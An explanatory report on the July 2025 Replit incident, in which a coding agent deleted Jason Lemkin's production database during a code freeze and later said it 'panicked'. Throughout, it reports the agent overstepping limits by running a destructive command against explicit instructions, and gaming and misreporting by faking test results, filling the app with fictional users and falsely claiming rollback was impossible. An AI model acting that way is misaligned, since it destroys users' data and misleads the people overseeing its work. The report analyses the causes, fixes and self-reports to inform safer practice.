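# The Replit agent that deleted a production database and said it "panicked"

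## What happened in July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had told it to change nothing. He soon got the data back, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The cause is less clear, because the best-known explanation came from the agent itself. When Lemkin questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and many news reports repeated this as the reason for the deletion.

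### The platform and its customer

Masad and the designer Haya Odeh started Replit in 2016. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, it began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. Customers now type a sentence into a chat box, and an agent designs, writes, tests and hosts the application. Building software this way is commonly called "vibe coding", a term that Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) traces to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Replit's annual revenue rate rose from $10 million at the end of 2024 to above $100 million by June 2025, according to SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint*. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* notes that the company's website billed the product as "the safest place for vibe coding".

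Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who start subscription software companies. He also invests in such companies through a fund in Palo Alto, California. He does not write code, so he built the app almost entirely by giving the agent instructions and clicking around to see what had broken.

### What a coding agent does

A language model is a program that continues text. On its own it can only write. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of what it writes takes effect on a computer. It works in a loop:

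1. The model receives its context, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment: the platform's standing instructions, the user's messages, the contents of files, and the output of earlier commands.
2. It writes the next piece of text, which may be a message to the user or a command.
3. If it is a command, ordinary software around the model runs it on the real files or the real database and adds the output to the context.
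4. The model starts again from the longer context, and the loop goes on until it writes a message that hands the turn back to the user.

A user's prohibition enters this loop as more text in the context. It makes the forbidden command less likely, but the agent can still run the command unless the surrounding software blocks it. The same loop also generates the agent's later explanations of what it did.

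A production database holds an app's live data. Developers normally try out changes on a separate development copy, where a mistake does little harm. Heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and production. Lemkin had not realised this.

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the code or the systems, usually so that a team can test before a release. Software companies can enforce a freeze with access permissions, but Lemkin's was only an instruction that he typed into the chat. A project file called replit.md also contained an instruction to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to messages from the agent that Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes.

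### The first week

Lemkin publicly numbered the days of his project. TechTarget matches Day 4 to 13 July and Day 8 to 17 July, which implies that he started on 10 July. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin's goal was a working app in 30 days.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates Lemkin's first blog post about the experience to 12 July. In that post, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future But Roll Your Own That's More Complicated*, Lemkin says he easily built a rough imitation of an existing AI product for fun, then started a second project "for real", something customers would pay for. After two and a half days and $200 of credits on the second project, he judged it 5 to 10 percent done. He was still delighted, and called pressing "Deploy" a "pure dopamine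 hit".

In a post headed Day 7, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25-a-month plan in three and a half days, and another $200 or more the day before. At that rate he expected to pay about $8,000 a month, and wrote that he was "not even mad about it". The Register dates the post 17 July. Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* dates it 16 July, which fits Lemkin's own count of days. Some of The Register's other dates also run a day late, which matters for the order of events below.

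By then Lemkin had been complaining for several days. Gil writes that on Day 4 the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, and that it had produced fake reports and filled the system with people who did not exist. In *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, a day-by-day digest of Lemkin's posts, Rebholz (2025) reports that he objected the same day that the agent had overwritten the app's database without asking. On Day 7 the agent wrote that it had been "lazy and deceptive" in making up test results from values written into the code in advance. The next day, 17 July, Lemkin posted that it "was lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting a unit test (a small automatic check that one piece of code works).

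Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's staff. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes a post in which he complained that the letter was "full of half truths, too". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places the letter on Day 8, before Lemkin found the database empty. If that order is right, Lemkin had already gotten the agent to admit deceit and apologize in writing before the episode that made it famous.

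### The deletion and the recovery

The deletion happened on 17 July or in the early hours of 18 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces Lemkin's Day 9 post, which is stamped 18 July. In it, Lemkin says that by the end of "yesterday" he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better, "And then -- it deleted our production database." No published log gives the hour.

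Lemkin learned of the deletion when he returned to the project. The agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in, "but now the database appears empty", and that something must have happened in between. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his data between sessions. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. It answered yes and listed what it had done, including running a schema push, a command that alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code. He asked it to rate the severity on a scale of 100, and it gave 95. When he asked why, its answers included the statement that it had panicked.

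The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback (restoring the project to an earlier saved state) could not bring the database back. He tried one anyway and it worked. LatestLY's copy of his post announcing this is dated 18 July, while The Register dates the post to 19 July. On either date, the data had been missing for about two days at most, and probably much less. Accounts differ slightly on who recovered it. Fast Company's interview with Masad, whose opening is reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says Replit did, while Fortune says Lemkin did it himself. Both can be true, since Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature.

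According to The Register, Lemkin resumed work on the app on 19 July with less enthusiasm. The next day he tried to impose another freeze and concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps like Replit". He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that. The Register dates this second violation to 20 July, though it may have been 19 July in the United States. Lemkin also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test would not delete a database.

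In a LinkedIn video, Jason Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. SaaStr wrote that the eleven warnings were about changes during the freeze. But The Register quotes the remark just after describing another of the agent's errors, a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may not have been about the real database.

Masad replied on X on 20 July, calling the deletion "Unacceptable" and announcing several fixes, mainly the separation of development and production databases. He wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July, and that Replit would refund him and "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened". Lemkin answered warmly. By 22 July, his post about the deletion had almost 2.5 million views, and he was building on Replit again because he thought the competing platforms would not be much better. In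 a later article for SaaStr, more than 100 days after he started vibe coding, he wrote that he had been unable to finish his first project, partly because he had picked a very complex product. That project was probably this app.

### How much was lost

The usual figures for the database, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, come from the agent's own message to Lemkin. SaaStr, which owned the data, repeated them in its write-up, which gives them some support, but nobody published a count from the database itself.

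The records were real business contacts, but the app was unfinished. Lemkin had spent nine days having the agent build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a contacts database. According to Heise, he said it was a demo app. The Stack called it a "pet project" for which "production" was "arguably a rather grand term". None of these reports identifies a customer who lost a service. Heise also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives the same figure for the time he had spent vibe coding before the deletion, so it is hard to read it as time lost to the deletion alone.

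Some accounts overstate the damage. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated", reports "permanent data loss". Lemkin's post about the rollback contradicts both. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more accurate in describing a false claim about rollback as "delaying recovery", but it also reports "significant data loss". The incident is best described as a temporary loss of real records from an app still under construction. If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim about rollback, he might have given up on recovering the data.

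### What the public can check

Almost everything known about the incident comes from Lemkin and Masad. Lemkin supplied a long series of posts on X, screenshots he selected from his chat with the agent, the LinkedIn video and SaaStr's articles, and he also spoke to Fortune. Masad supplied his own posts and spoke to Fast Company. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his precise prompts or the entire sequence of events. Replit did not publish its logs. The Register described the screenshots as what "appear to be" Replit messages. There is no good reason to think the screenshots were fabricated, since Masad accepted the central fact within days. But they show the conversation after the deletion far better than they show the agent's earlier work, where the cause lies.

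The agent's underlying model is also uncertain. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both made by Anthropic. Heise reports that by the time of the confession, Lemkin was "apparently" using Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 for reasons of cost and performance. Neither outlet cites a statement from Replit or Anthropic. The agent probably used a Claude 4 model, but it is unknown which of the two issued the command and whether the same one later explained it.

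A postmortem, a written account of a software failure that normally includes a timeline and a cause drawn from logs, could have settled much of this. Replit seems never to have published the one that Masad promised. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of seven posts from Replit's blog, covers a follow-up on safety titled *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. Replit separately announced its new development and production databases that month. Going by the summaries, both posts describe product features: saved checkpoints, rollback, separate databases, and better access for the agent to Replit's documentation. Neither summary mentions a reconstruction of what the agent did on the night of 17 July.

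## What deleted the data

Without Replit's logs, the best clue to what happened is a command the agent named when Lemkin questioned it. 80.lv's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's message at length. The agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission after seeing that the database "appeared empty", and that it had thought this was safe because "Drizzle said 'No changes detected.'"

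"npm run" starts a script defined in the project's files, so "db:push" could be almost any command. It was most likely a schema push by Drizzle, a toolkit for describing database tables in code. The agent mentioned Drizzle, and according to Replit's *Development and production databases*, a documentation page from 2026, the platform uses drizzle-kit, Drizzle's command-line program, to update databases. This is an inference, because nobody has published the script from Lemkin's project, and other toolkits have similar commands, such as Prisma's *db push*.

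### How a schema push can empty a table

A schema is the list of a database's tables and columns, as distinct from the rows of data in them. Developers who use Drizzle write the schema in code, and when they change the code they have to bring the real database into line. Drizzle's documentation breaks a push into four steps:

1. The program reads the table definitions in the code.
2. It connects to the database and reads the tables that exist there.
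3. It compares the two and generates commands in SQL, the standard database language, that would make the database match the code.
4. It runs those commands on the database.

Suppose that an app keeps 1,000 people in a table called "executives". While rewriting a page, an agent changes the table's name in the code to "contacts" and then runs a push. The program finds a table in the database that the code no longer mentions, and a table in the code that the database lacks. If it treats them as unrelated, it generates this:

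```sql
DROP TABLE executives;
CREATE TABLE contacts (id serial PRIMARY KEY, name text, company text);
```

The DROP command deletes the old table with its 1,000 rows, and the CREATE command makes a new, empty one. The database now matches the code. The app looks for people in "contacts" and finds none, although no part of the software has malfunctioned. Replit warns its users that anyone who renames a table has to confirm the rename when publishing, "or the data is dropped".

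The comparison covers only the tables' structure, so if the code and the database already match, a push has nothing to run and deletes no data. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, calls db:push "a wrapper around DROP and CREATE", which is too strong. Tianzhou also writes that the command dropped all of Lemkin's tables at 4:26 AM, but cites no log for this.

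Drizzle normally asks for confirmation before it runs a command that would lose data, but the prompt can be unexpected. In the help thread *push not detecting existing constraint and then failing with error*, a developer describes a push that tried to add a uniqueness rule to a table of 29 items, although the rule was already in place. The prompt was "Do you want to truncate topics table?", meaning delete every row. In *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, another developer, jeflopo, had to decide whether to approve the deletion of several tables. Because of a configuration mistake, the push was managing a different part of the database from the one the code described.

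A person who sees such a question can stop and investigate, but Drizzle's "force" option accepts every data-loss command automatically. A copy of the command reference hosted by Mintlify warns that this "may truncate tables or delete data". The reference also lists a "strict" option, which makes the program ask before any change. Drizzle's current documentation adds an "explain" option, which prints the planned commands without running them. Whether Lemkin's script included "force" is unknown. Without it, the agent could still have approved the deletion by typing the answer.

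### Was the database already empty?

The agent wrote that it ran the push because the database appeared empty, but if the data was already gone, the push cannot have deleted it.

The remark about "No changes detected" adds to the confusion. If the push printed those words, it found nothing to alter and deleted nothing. The agent also could not have relied on them when deciding to run the push, because they would have appeared only afterward. An earlier command may have printed them instead, but that would not have guaranteed that a push was safe. The developer with the uniqueness rule ran another Drizzle command, "generate", which found nothing to change, and then ran a push and got a prompt about truncating the table.

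At least three readings fit what the agent wrote:

- An earlier command had emptied the tables. Lemkin and the agent had spent the day rewriting the app's core pages, and this may well have involved changing table definitions and pushing them. Something similar seems to have happened to the Replit user who started the forum thread *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*. That user's agent reported that all the data tables were "completely empty" after a database migration for a new feature. If Lemkin's data went the same way, the agent confessed to the wrong command.
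- The data was still there, but the queries looked in the wrong place. A query finds nothing if the app has connected to a different database, or if it asks for a newly defined table. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes spending eight hours getting the agent to find a production database that it had lost by connecting to another one. If the push then destroyed Lemkin's intact data, the agent was right both that the database had appeared empty and that the push had wiped it. It is also conceivable that nothing was ever deleted and the rollback simply restored the right connection, but Masad's confirmation of the deletion counts against that.
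- The push came first, and the agent got the order wrong. The empty queries would then have been a result of the push and could not have been the reason for it.

A timestamped log of the commands that reached the database, with their results, would show which of these explanations is right. If an earlier command deleted the data, the log would show a deletion before the push. If the queries looked in the wrong place, it would show empty results while the original tables still held their rows. If the agent reversed the order, the first empty results would appear after the push.

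Replit could probably have found out even without that log. Postgres, the database software that Replit uses, keeps an internal catalog of its tables. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* explains that deleting all the rows of a table leaves different traces in that catalog than dropping and recreating the table, though the two look the same to a user. Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's development databases, says Replit can open a copy of a database as it stood at an exact past moment, together with the agent's memory from that time. A rollback did recover Lemkin's data, so an earlier state of the database must have survived. Replit could have opened a copy from just before the push and counted the rows, but it has not published the result of any such check.

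### Why the command could reach live data

If data was really lost, the agent could destroy live records while doing ordinary development work. SaaStr calls the single shared database the biggest issue. Replit concedes that under the old arrangement "unintended development changes could affect production apps".

A schema push is a routine command during development. Drizzle recommends it for rapid prototyping and says some teams also use it on production applications. The agent seems to have used it habitually. In the forum thread *PostgreSQL Database Migrations*, a Replit user complains that the agent frequently runs db:push and continues without checking that the change was made. Lemkin's project had no disposable copy of the database to run it on.

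The agent also had permission to change the database. Before running a command, a database checks the permissions of the account that sent it. If the agent's account had had read-only access, the database would have rejected a DROP command regardless of why the model sent it.

The freeze changed none of those permissions. It was text in the model's context, and the database received only SQL commands, which contained no information about the freeze. Tianzhou, whose employer sells software that controls agents' access to databases, likewise says that a rule in a prompt asks an agent to comply but can't force it to.

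Prisma, a rival to Drizzle, has since built one such rule into its software. According to Prisma's *agents md for databases*, versions released since August 2025 detect when a coding agent, including Replit's, is running the tool. If the agent tries to force a complete reset of the database, the command fails and prints an instruction to stop and explain to the user what happened. The model can ignore the instruction, but the reset will not have run.

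### What Replit changed

Replit's main fix was to separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the July 2025 beta, which gave new apps a development database by default and required developers to move changes into production themselves. Heise reported that existing apps would get the separation within weeks.

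Replit's separation of development and production databases was slow and messy. In a thread titled *Development Database?*, a user noticed that Replit had begun labeling a database containing real customers' data as the development database, and could find no production database. Replit didn't move new development databases onto its own infrastructure until December 2025. Its 2026 documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an older app uses one database for both purposes.

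For apps on the new arrangement, the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. A careless change to a table definition can still reach live data, because publishing an app uses drizzle-kit to apply the structural changes to production. But Replit now flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The publishing software thus enforces a rule much like the one Lemkin wrote in replit.md, which told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

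Replit added the planning mode in response to the failed freeze. "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear", Masad wrote in a statement quoted by Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. By October, users could discuss designs and draw up task lists with the agent without any change to their code or data (Sawers, 2025). The mode works as a freeze for as long as the user stays in it. SaaStr doubted that it would "truly enforce code freezes", and it is little help to someone who wants the agent to keep building one part of an app while leaving another part alone, which requires permissions on the part to be protected.

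Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. This would not have prevented the deletion, but it might have prevented the false claim that a rollback was impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes the documentation at the time as saying that a rollback covers "any database changes", but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to it. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users now recover the two databases separately, with a rollback for development and a restore to any point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, for production.

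### Two senses of "cause"

The shared database, the agent's write access and the unenforced freeze made the deletion possible. This explanation doesn't depend on the model's state of mind. A calm agent could have dropped the same tables during a routine push, and restricting the agent to a development copy would have protected the live data even if it "panicked".

The other question is why the model chose that command instead of stopping to ask Lemkin what to do. "I panicked" would explain only that choice, and there are more ordinary possible explanations. The agent may have been finishing a change to the table definitions, which is usually followed by a push. Empty query results in its context may also have made a repair command a likely continuation, much as an error message leads a coding agent to attempt a fix. The context included the instruction to change nothing, but also many earlier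 requests to build and repair the app.

None of these candidate explanations has been tested against the incident. Replit could make a repeat much less likely without knowing which was right, because its main fix limits what a command can do, regardless of why the model wrote it. Finding out why the model wrote the deletion command would require at least the full context it had when it did so, and the public has only what the agent wrote afterwards.

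## What the agent wrote, and which parts can be checked

Lemkin posted the agent's explanation as screenshots, and news outlets quoted different parts of them. The quotes overlap enough that readers can put most of the conversation in order and see which of Lemkin's questions already contained the answer the agent gave.

### The questioning

The agent's first message only reported that the database was empty, but soon afterwards it blamed itself. Hackaday quotes a message in which it wrote "I understand you're not okay with me making database changes without permission", so Lemkin had probably just objected to that. The agent also wrote that it had run the schema push "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Heise and 80.lv both place this message before Lemkin questioned the agent at greater length. None of his quoted questions mentions panic, so the agent seems to have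 introduced the word itself.

The rest of the admission draws more on Lemkin's own words. Tom's Hardware quotes his next question: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already mentions the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. A LinkedIn post titled *I destroyed months of your work in seconds* reproduces the reply, which begins "Yes. I deleted the entire database without permission" and then repeats the rest of the question with the word "active" added. The "yes" therefore adds very little evidence beyond what Lemkin had just typed.

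The agent also gave a sequence of events that was not in the question. It wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored the directive against changes, run a destructive command without asking, and destroyed months of work in seconds. Tom's Hardware places the remark about panic slightly later, when Lemkin was asking why the deletion had happened.

The agent's two explanations are hard to reconcile. In the earlier message, it wrote that it "thought it would be a 'safe' operation" because Drizzle had reported no changes, which describes a mistaken judgment about risk. Its other explanation, that it "panicked instead of thinking", describes acting without judgment. A frightened person might do some of each, but readers can't tell from the two messages which explanation, if either, describes what led to the command.

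The order of events is also unclear. According to 80.lv, the agent wrote that Lemkin had "immediately" said "No" and "Stop", but that it was already too late. If so, Lemkin was at the keyboard when the push ran. Yet Fast Company, as reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reports that he returned to the project to find the records gone. Both accounts could be true if he came back to an empty database and the agent then ran the push in front of him, but in that case the push did not empty it. The agent may also have invented Lemkin's objections or been wrong about when he made them. Lemkin's side of the conversation would settle this, but he did not post it in full.

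The agent called the deletion "catastrophic beyond measure", in a passage that Landymore quotes. Lemkin then asked it to score the severity, and it answered 95 out of 100. The score matches the tone of the messages around it, but it is not a measurement of the damage. No report mentions a definition of what 50 or 100 would mean, and the agent was also falsely telling Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

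Lemkin had asked for the earlier apology letter too. Athrappully quotes his complaint that the agent "hid the worst facts in the first apology letter", which suggests there was more than one version. An apology written on request is weak evidence that the writer did anything. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger confronts ChatGPT over advice it never gave, to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologizes.

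### Which claims hold up

Some of the agent's statements concern events that other people could observe. Others concern what went on inside the model.

| What the agent wrote | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted data from the production database | Confirmed | Masad publicly said the same |
| It ignored an instruction to change nothing | Confirmed | Lemkin gave the instruction, and Masad accepted his complaint about the freeze |
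| The schema push caused the deletion | Unverified | Replit has published no log of the commands |
| Lemkin immediately said "No" and "Stop" | Doubtful | It fits poorly with reports that he returned to an empty database |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Doubtful | Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days |
| A rollback was impossible | False | Lemkin tried one and it worked |
| It had destroyed all versions of the database | False | An earlier version survived and Lemkin restored it |
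| It thought the push was safe | Not checkable from outside | A log could show Drizzle's message, but not what the model made of it |
| It panicked | Not checkable from outside | A log would show commands and their results, not a state of mind |

Lemkin already knew or suspected most of the confirmed claims when he asked. Most of the false and doubtful claims make the damage sound worse than it was.

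SaaStr may have spent months collecting the contacts, but none of the reports shows that the agent had any information about how long this took. Its phrase "months of work" may simply be what people usually write after losing data. The LinkedIn post suggests something similar about the panic. It points out that language models train on posts by distressed beginners who have accidentally dropped their tables, and argues that these "panic scenarios" sometimes echo in a model's output. This is plausible for both phrases, but the post does not test it.

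### The false claim about rollback

The agent's most consequential false statement was that the data could not be recovered. *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that when Lemkin asked whether the damage could be undone, the agent said no. In ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, Lemkin says the agent assured him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that in this case "it had destroyed all database versions". According to Heise, the agent also told him that there were no automatic backups.

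TechTarget quotes Masad's partial explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". In the same post, which LatestLY quotes, he wrote that Replit had backups and offered "a one-click restore for your entire project state".

The missing documentation explains why the agent lacked the right answer, but not why it gave a definite wrong one instead of writing that it did not know. Most likely, the model relied on what is generally true of databases. On an ordinary database without a backup, a dropped table is gone, and restoring an older version of the code does not bring back the rows, so the agent's answer would have been correct for many other projects. Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, described the general problem to TechTarget: "The model does not know what it doesn't know".

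The agent's claim that it had destroyed every version is harder to explain by a lack of documentation, because it concerns the agent's own actions and not a product feature. Documentation could have told the agent that saved versions existed, but the agent didn't need documentation to avoid claiming it had destroyed them. Nothing it is known to have run would have destroyed them.

Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database" and "would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong". Taken literally, this means that no deletion took place, which contradicts Masad. Lemkin more likely meant that he would have challenged the claim that the data was permanently lost. Scepticism would have shortened the time he believed this, but he was not suggesting that it would have prevented the deletion, since he also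 said that "the same things would have happened" even if he had known better.

He could test that claim by pressing Replit's rollback button, which showed within minutes that the agent was wrong. There is no similar way to check "I panicked", which the agent wrote in the same conversation. The rollback error doesn't show that the remark about panic was also false, but it does show that the agent could describe its own actions confidently and in detail and still be wrong.

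### The 4,000 fictional people

Several outlets say the agent invented data to hide the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent tried to cover up the incident "by fabricating reports and user data". The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary also says the agent fabricated data to cover up the error.

The invented data began too early for that, since the first fake people date from 13 July, at least four days before the deletion. Rebholz says the agent added the fake people to help it resolve problems in the app, and Gil mentions a "parallel, fake algorithm" that made the system look as if it worked.

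The figure of 4,000 is harder to date. Neither Gil nor Rebholz uses it when describing the early fakes. Cybernews had reported it by 21 July, in an article based partly on Lemkin's LinkedIn video. So the 4,000 fake people could be the ones from 13 July, a later batch, or a batch made after the deletion.

Whatever their date, the fake records can hardly have been a cover-up of the deletion. When Lemkin came back, the database appeared empty, and the agent told him so. Thousands of fake records might have hidden the loss if they had been in the database then, but they were not, and any added later would have come after he already knew.

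Lemkin's own account gives some support to the idea of a cover-up. In the post announcing the deletion, which Athrappully quotes, he said the agent "hid and lied about it". He said it had falsely claimed that unit tests passed, and that he had caught it when a batch process failed. His evidence of concealment was the test results, not the fictional people. iHeart's *AI Deletes Developer's Database, Says It "Panicked"* (2025) describes the cover-up as "falsifying test results" and lists the 4,000 fake accounts separately.

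### The eleven warnings

Accounts also disagree about what Lemkin had forbidden "11 times in ALL CAPS". iHeart and SaaStr connect the eleven warnings with the code freeze. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, says Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to create fake user data. Cybernews puts the quotation after a sentence about unwanted changes to the code.

Lemkin's quoted words, "I never asked to do this, and it did it on its own," do not settle the question because it is unclear what "this" refers to. The sentence sounds more like a complaint about something the agent had made, such as a database of fictional people, than about a broken freeze. But SaaStr is Lemkin's own company and ought to know what he meant. The full video would probably resolve the question. Either way, the freeze and the directive in replit.md show that he had forbidden changes.

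### Lies, errors and confabulations

Lemkin repeatedly said that the agent lied. Cybernews quotes him as saying in the LinkedIn video that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose".

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. An error is a false statement the speaker believes is true, usually because of bad information or faulty reasoning. A confabulation is an account that fills a gap in the speaker's knowledge, without intent to deceive. It can be true, but only by luck, because nothing the speaker knew supported it.

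Simon Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* argued in 2023 that bluntly warning the public matters more than choosing the right word for false output. That makes sense for a warning, but after a failure, the fix depends on whether the agent was mistaken or lying. Better documentation can prevent a mistake about rollback, but it would not stop a model from concealing the right answer.

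It is hard to say whether a language model can intend to deceive, but investigators can start by checking the model's context. If the context contained the correct information and the model wrote the opposite, lying is a serious possibility, although the model may have overlooked the information. If the context contained misleading information, the model most likely made an error. If the context contained nothing on the subject, the model probably confabulated.

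By this test, the claim about rollback was probably a confabulation. Masad says that the agent lacked the relevant documentation, and none of the reports mentions a misleading document that it used instead. The claim also made the agent's mistake look worse, so a lie would have been a strange choice. 80.lv quotes Lemkin asking both why Replit did "lie" and why it did "not know about how this feature worked", but if the agent didn't know how rollback worked, its statement was not a lie.

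The misreported unit tests are the strongest candidate for a lie. On Day 7 the agent admitted that it had made up test results using hard-coded values. It had presumably written that code itself, so its context may well have shown that the results were worthless when it reported them. Heise also describes a performance report that falsely said almost all systems were working.

The agent may not have invented the test result. A test that compares one fixed value with another can pass even if the app is broken or the database is empty. If the agent ran such a test and said it passed, that statement was accurate but misled the user about the app. Distinguishing this from an invented result would require the test code, the output of the test run and the agent's message to Lemkin. The reports include only Lemkin's description and the agent's later admission.

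Programmers routinely fill an unfinished app with fictional people to check that its pages display properly. Such records are not statements, so they are not lies in themselves, but it is deceptive to present them as real or use them to make a broken feature look finished. Lemkin says that the agent used fake data to cover up bugs. It would have been deceptive for the agent to tell him that a feature worked when it knew the feature was only displaying made-up records. Adding sample data and failing to mention it would have been poor work, and possibly nothing worse. The published quotations don't include what the agent told him when it created the records.

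Cybernews quotes Lemkin's summary of the agent's admission that it "lied on purpose", but gives neither the agent's words nor the question that led to them. The timing of the admission is also uncertain. Lemkin says in the video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week" and that the agent had lied "all weekend". He started on Thursday 10 July, so he could hardly have reached 80 hours by that Sunday. The weekend he meant was more likely 19–20 July, after the deletion.

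An admission of lying on purpose is a self-report with the same weakness as "I panicked", because it describes a motive that nobody outside the model observed. If Lemkin asked something like "Did you lie on purpose?", the agent may simply have agreed, as it did when he asked about the deletion. A record showing that the agent had received the correct test results and reported different ones would be much better evidence of a lie than its later admission.

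### Does pressing for a confession make an agent worse?

In *Do not yell at the language model*, Sean Goedecke argues that Lemkin's style of questioning may have made further mistakes more likely. He infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent until it admitted to making things up.

Goedecke argues that a model needs some representation of the kind of person who would write the next message in order to continue a conversation plausibly. Training makes this character a cheerful, helpful assistant by default, but the conversation can shift it. The model's own earlier messages influence the character strongly because each new message has to fit with them. If the model has called the user "bro" once, it is more likely to do so again. Goedecke thinks a visible mistake similarly shifts the character from a competent assistant towards an incompetent one, so making the model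 dwell on the mistake is "a really bad idea".

Goedecke advises correcting the model briefly and moving on, or starting a new conversation. Where the software allows it, the best option is to edit the message that came before the mistake, so that the mistake is no longer in the context.

Goedecke's essay offers no measurements. Its closest thing to evidence is prefilling, a technique in which a user writes the model's first response so that later responses will resemble it. This supports the claim that a model's earlier text influences its later text, but doesn't show that an admission of fault leads to more faulty code. An admission could also have the opposite effect, since people who have just admitted a serious mistake often describe how they will be more careful. The Stack mocks the idea of scolding a language model like an employee, but its editor concedes in an aside that "this does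 sometimes work".

The Replit incident fits Goedecke's account but does little to confirm it. The agent apparently deleted the database after writing the apology letter, and it broke a freeze again after confessing. But it had been overwriting the app and inventing people since Day 4, before any of the admissions that the reports quote. The app was also becoming more complicated, which could have caused more mistakes no matter how politely Lemkin wrote.

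A fair test would start many copies of an agent from the same saved point, just after a mistake. Half would get a short correction and half would have to confess and apologise, and then all would do the same coding tasks. If Goedecke is right, the agents that confessed would make more errors. Lemkin's project was a single run with no comparison, so it can't separate the effect of his questioning from the faults that led him to question the agent.

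## How news reports used the confession

Lemkin posted his screenshots on 18 July 2025, and within about ten days the agent's remark that it had panicked had appeared on technology sites, in local news and on commercial radio. None of the reports discussed here cites evidence for the claim beyond those screenshots. The reports differ in how far they present it as fact.

### Quoting, attributing and asserting

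A reporter can pass on a self-report in three ways:

- Quoting it means reproducing the words.
- Attributing it means restating the content with a phrase such as "the agent said" or "the agent admitted".
- Asserting it means stating the content as fact, in the outlet's own voice.

The screenshots show that the agent wrote "I panicked", so news reports that attribute those words to it are accurate. Reports that the agent deleted the database because it panicked are accurate only if it was in a state that can properly be called panic and that state led to the command.

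BGR asserted the panic most plainly in its headline, *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked*. Nearly three months after the event, Griffin (2025) still presented the panic as fact in *Replits AI coder panics then goes rogue and deletes the company database*. PC Gamer instead put the remark about panic in quotation marks, at the end of a headline that begins *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* (2025).

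The table sorts fourteen headlines and passages that mention panic or build on it. These are illustrative examples, so they don't show how common each form was. If an undated article mentions Masad's reply, the table gives the date of that reply as the article's earliest possible date.

| Form | Outlet | Date (2025) | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | PC Gamer, headline | 23 July or earlier | "I panicked instead of thinking" |
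| Quoted | 80.lv, subheading | 19 July or later | "I panicked." |
| Quoted | Tom's Hardware, subheading | 20 July or later | "the AI agent 'panicked'" |
| Quoted | Landymore, Futurism | 20 July or later | "Explaining what happened, the AI wrote", then the quotation |
| Attributed | Fortune, summary | 23 July | "admitted to … panicking in response to empty queries" |
| Attributed | Gil, Gizmodo | about 23 July | "admitted to having 'panicked'" |
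| Attributed | The Stack | late July | "claiming it 'panicked'" |
| Attributed | SFist, text | 26 July | "admitting it 'panicked'" |
| Attributed | iHeart, headline | 27 July | "Says It 'Panicked'" |
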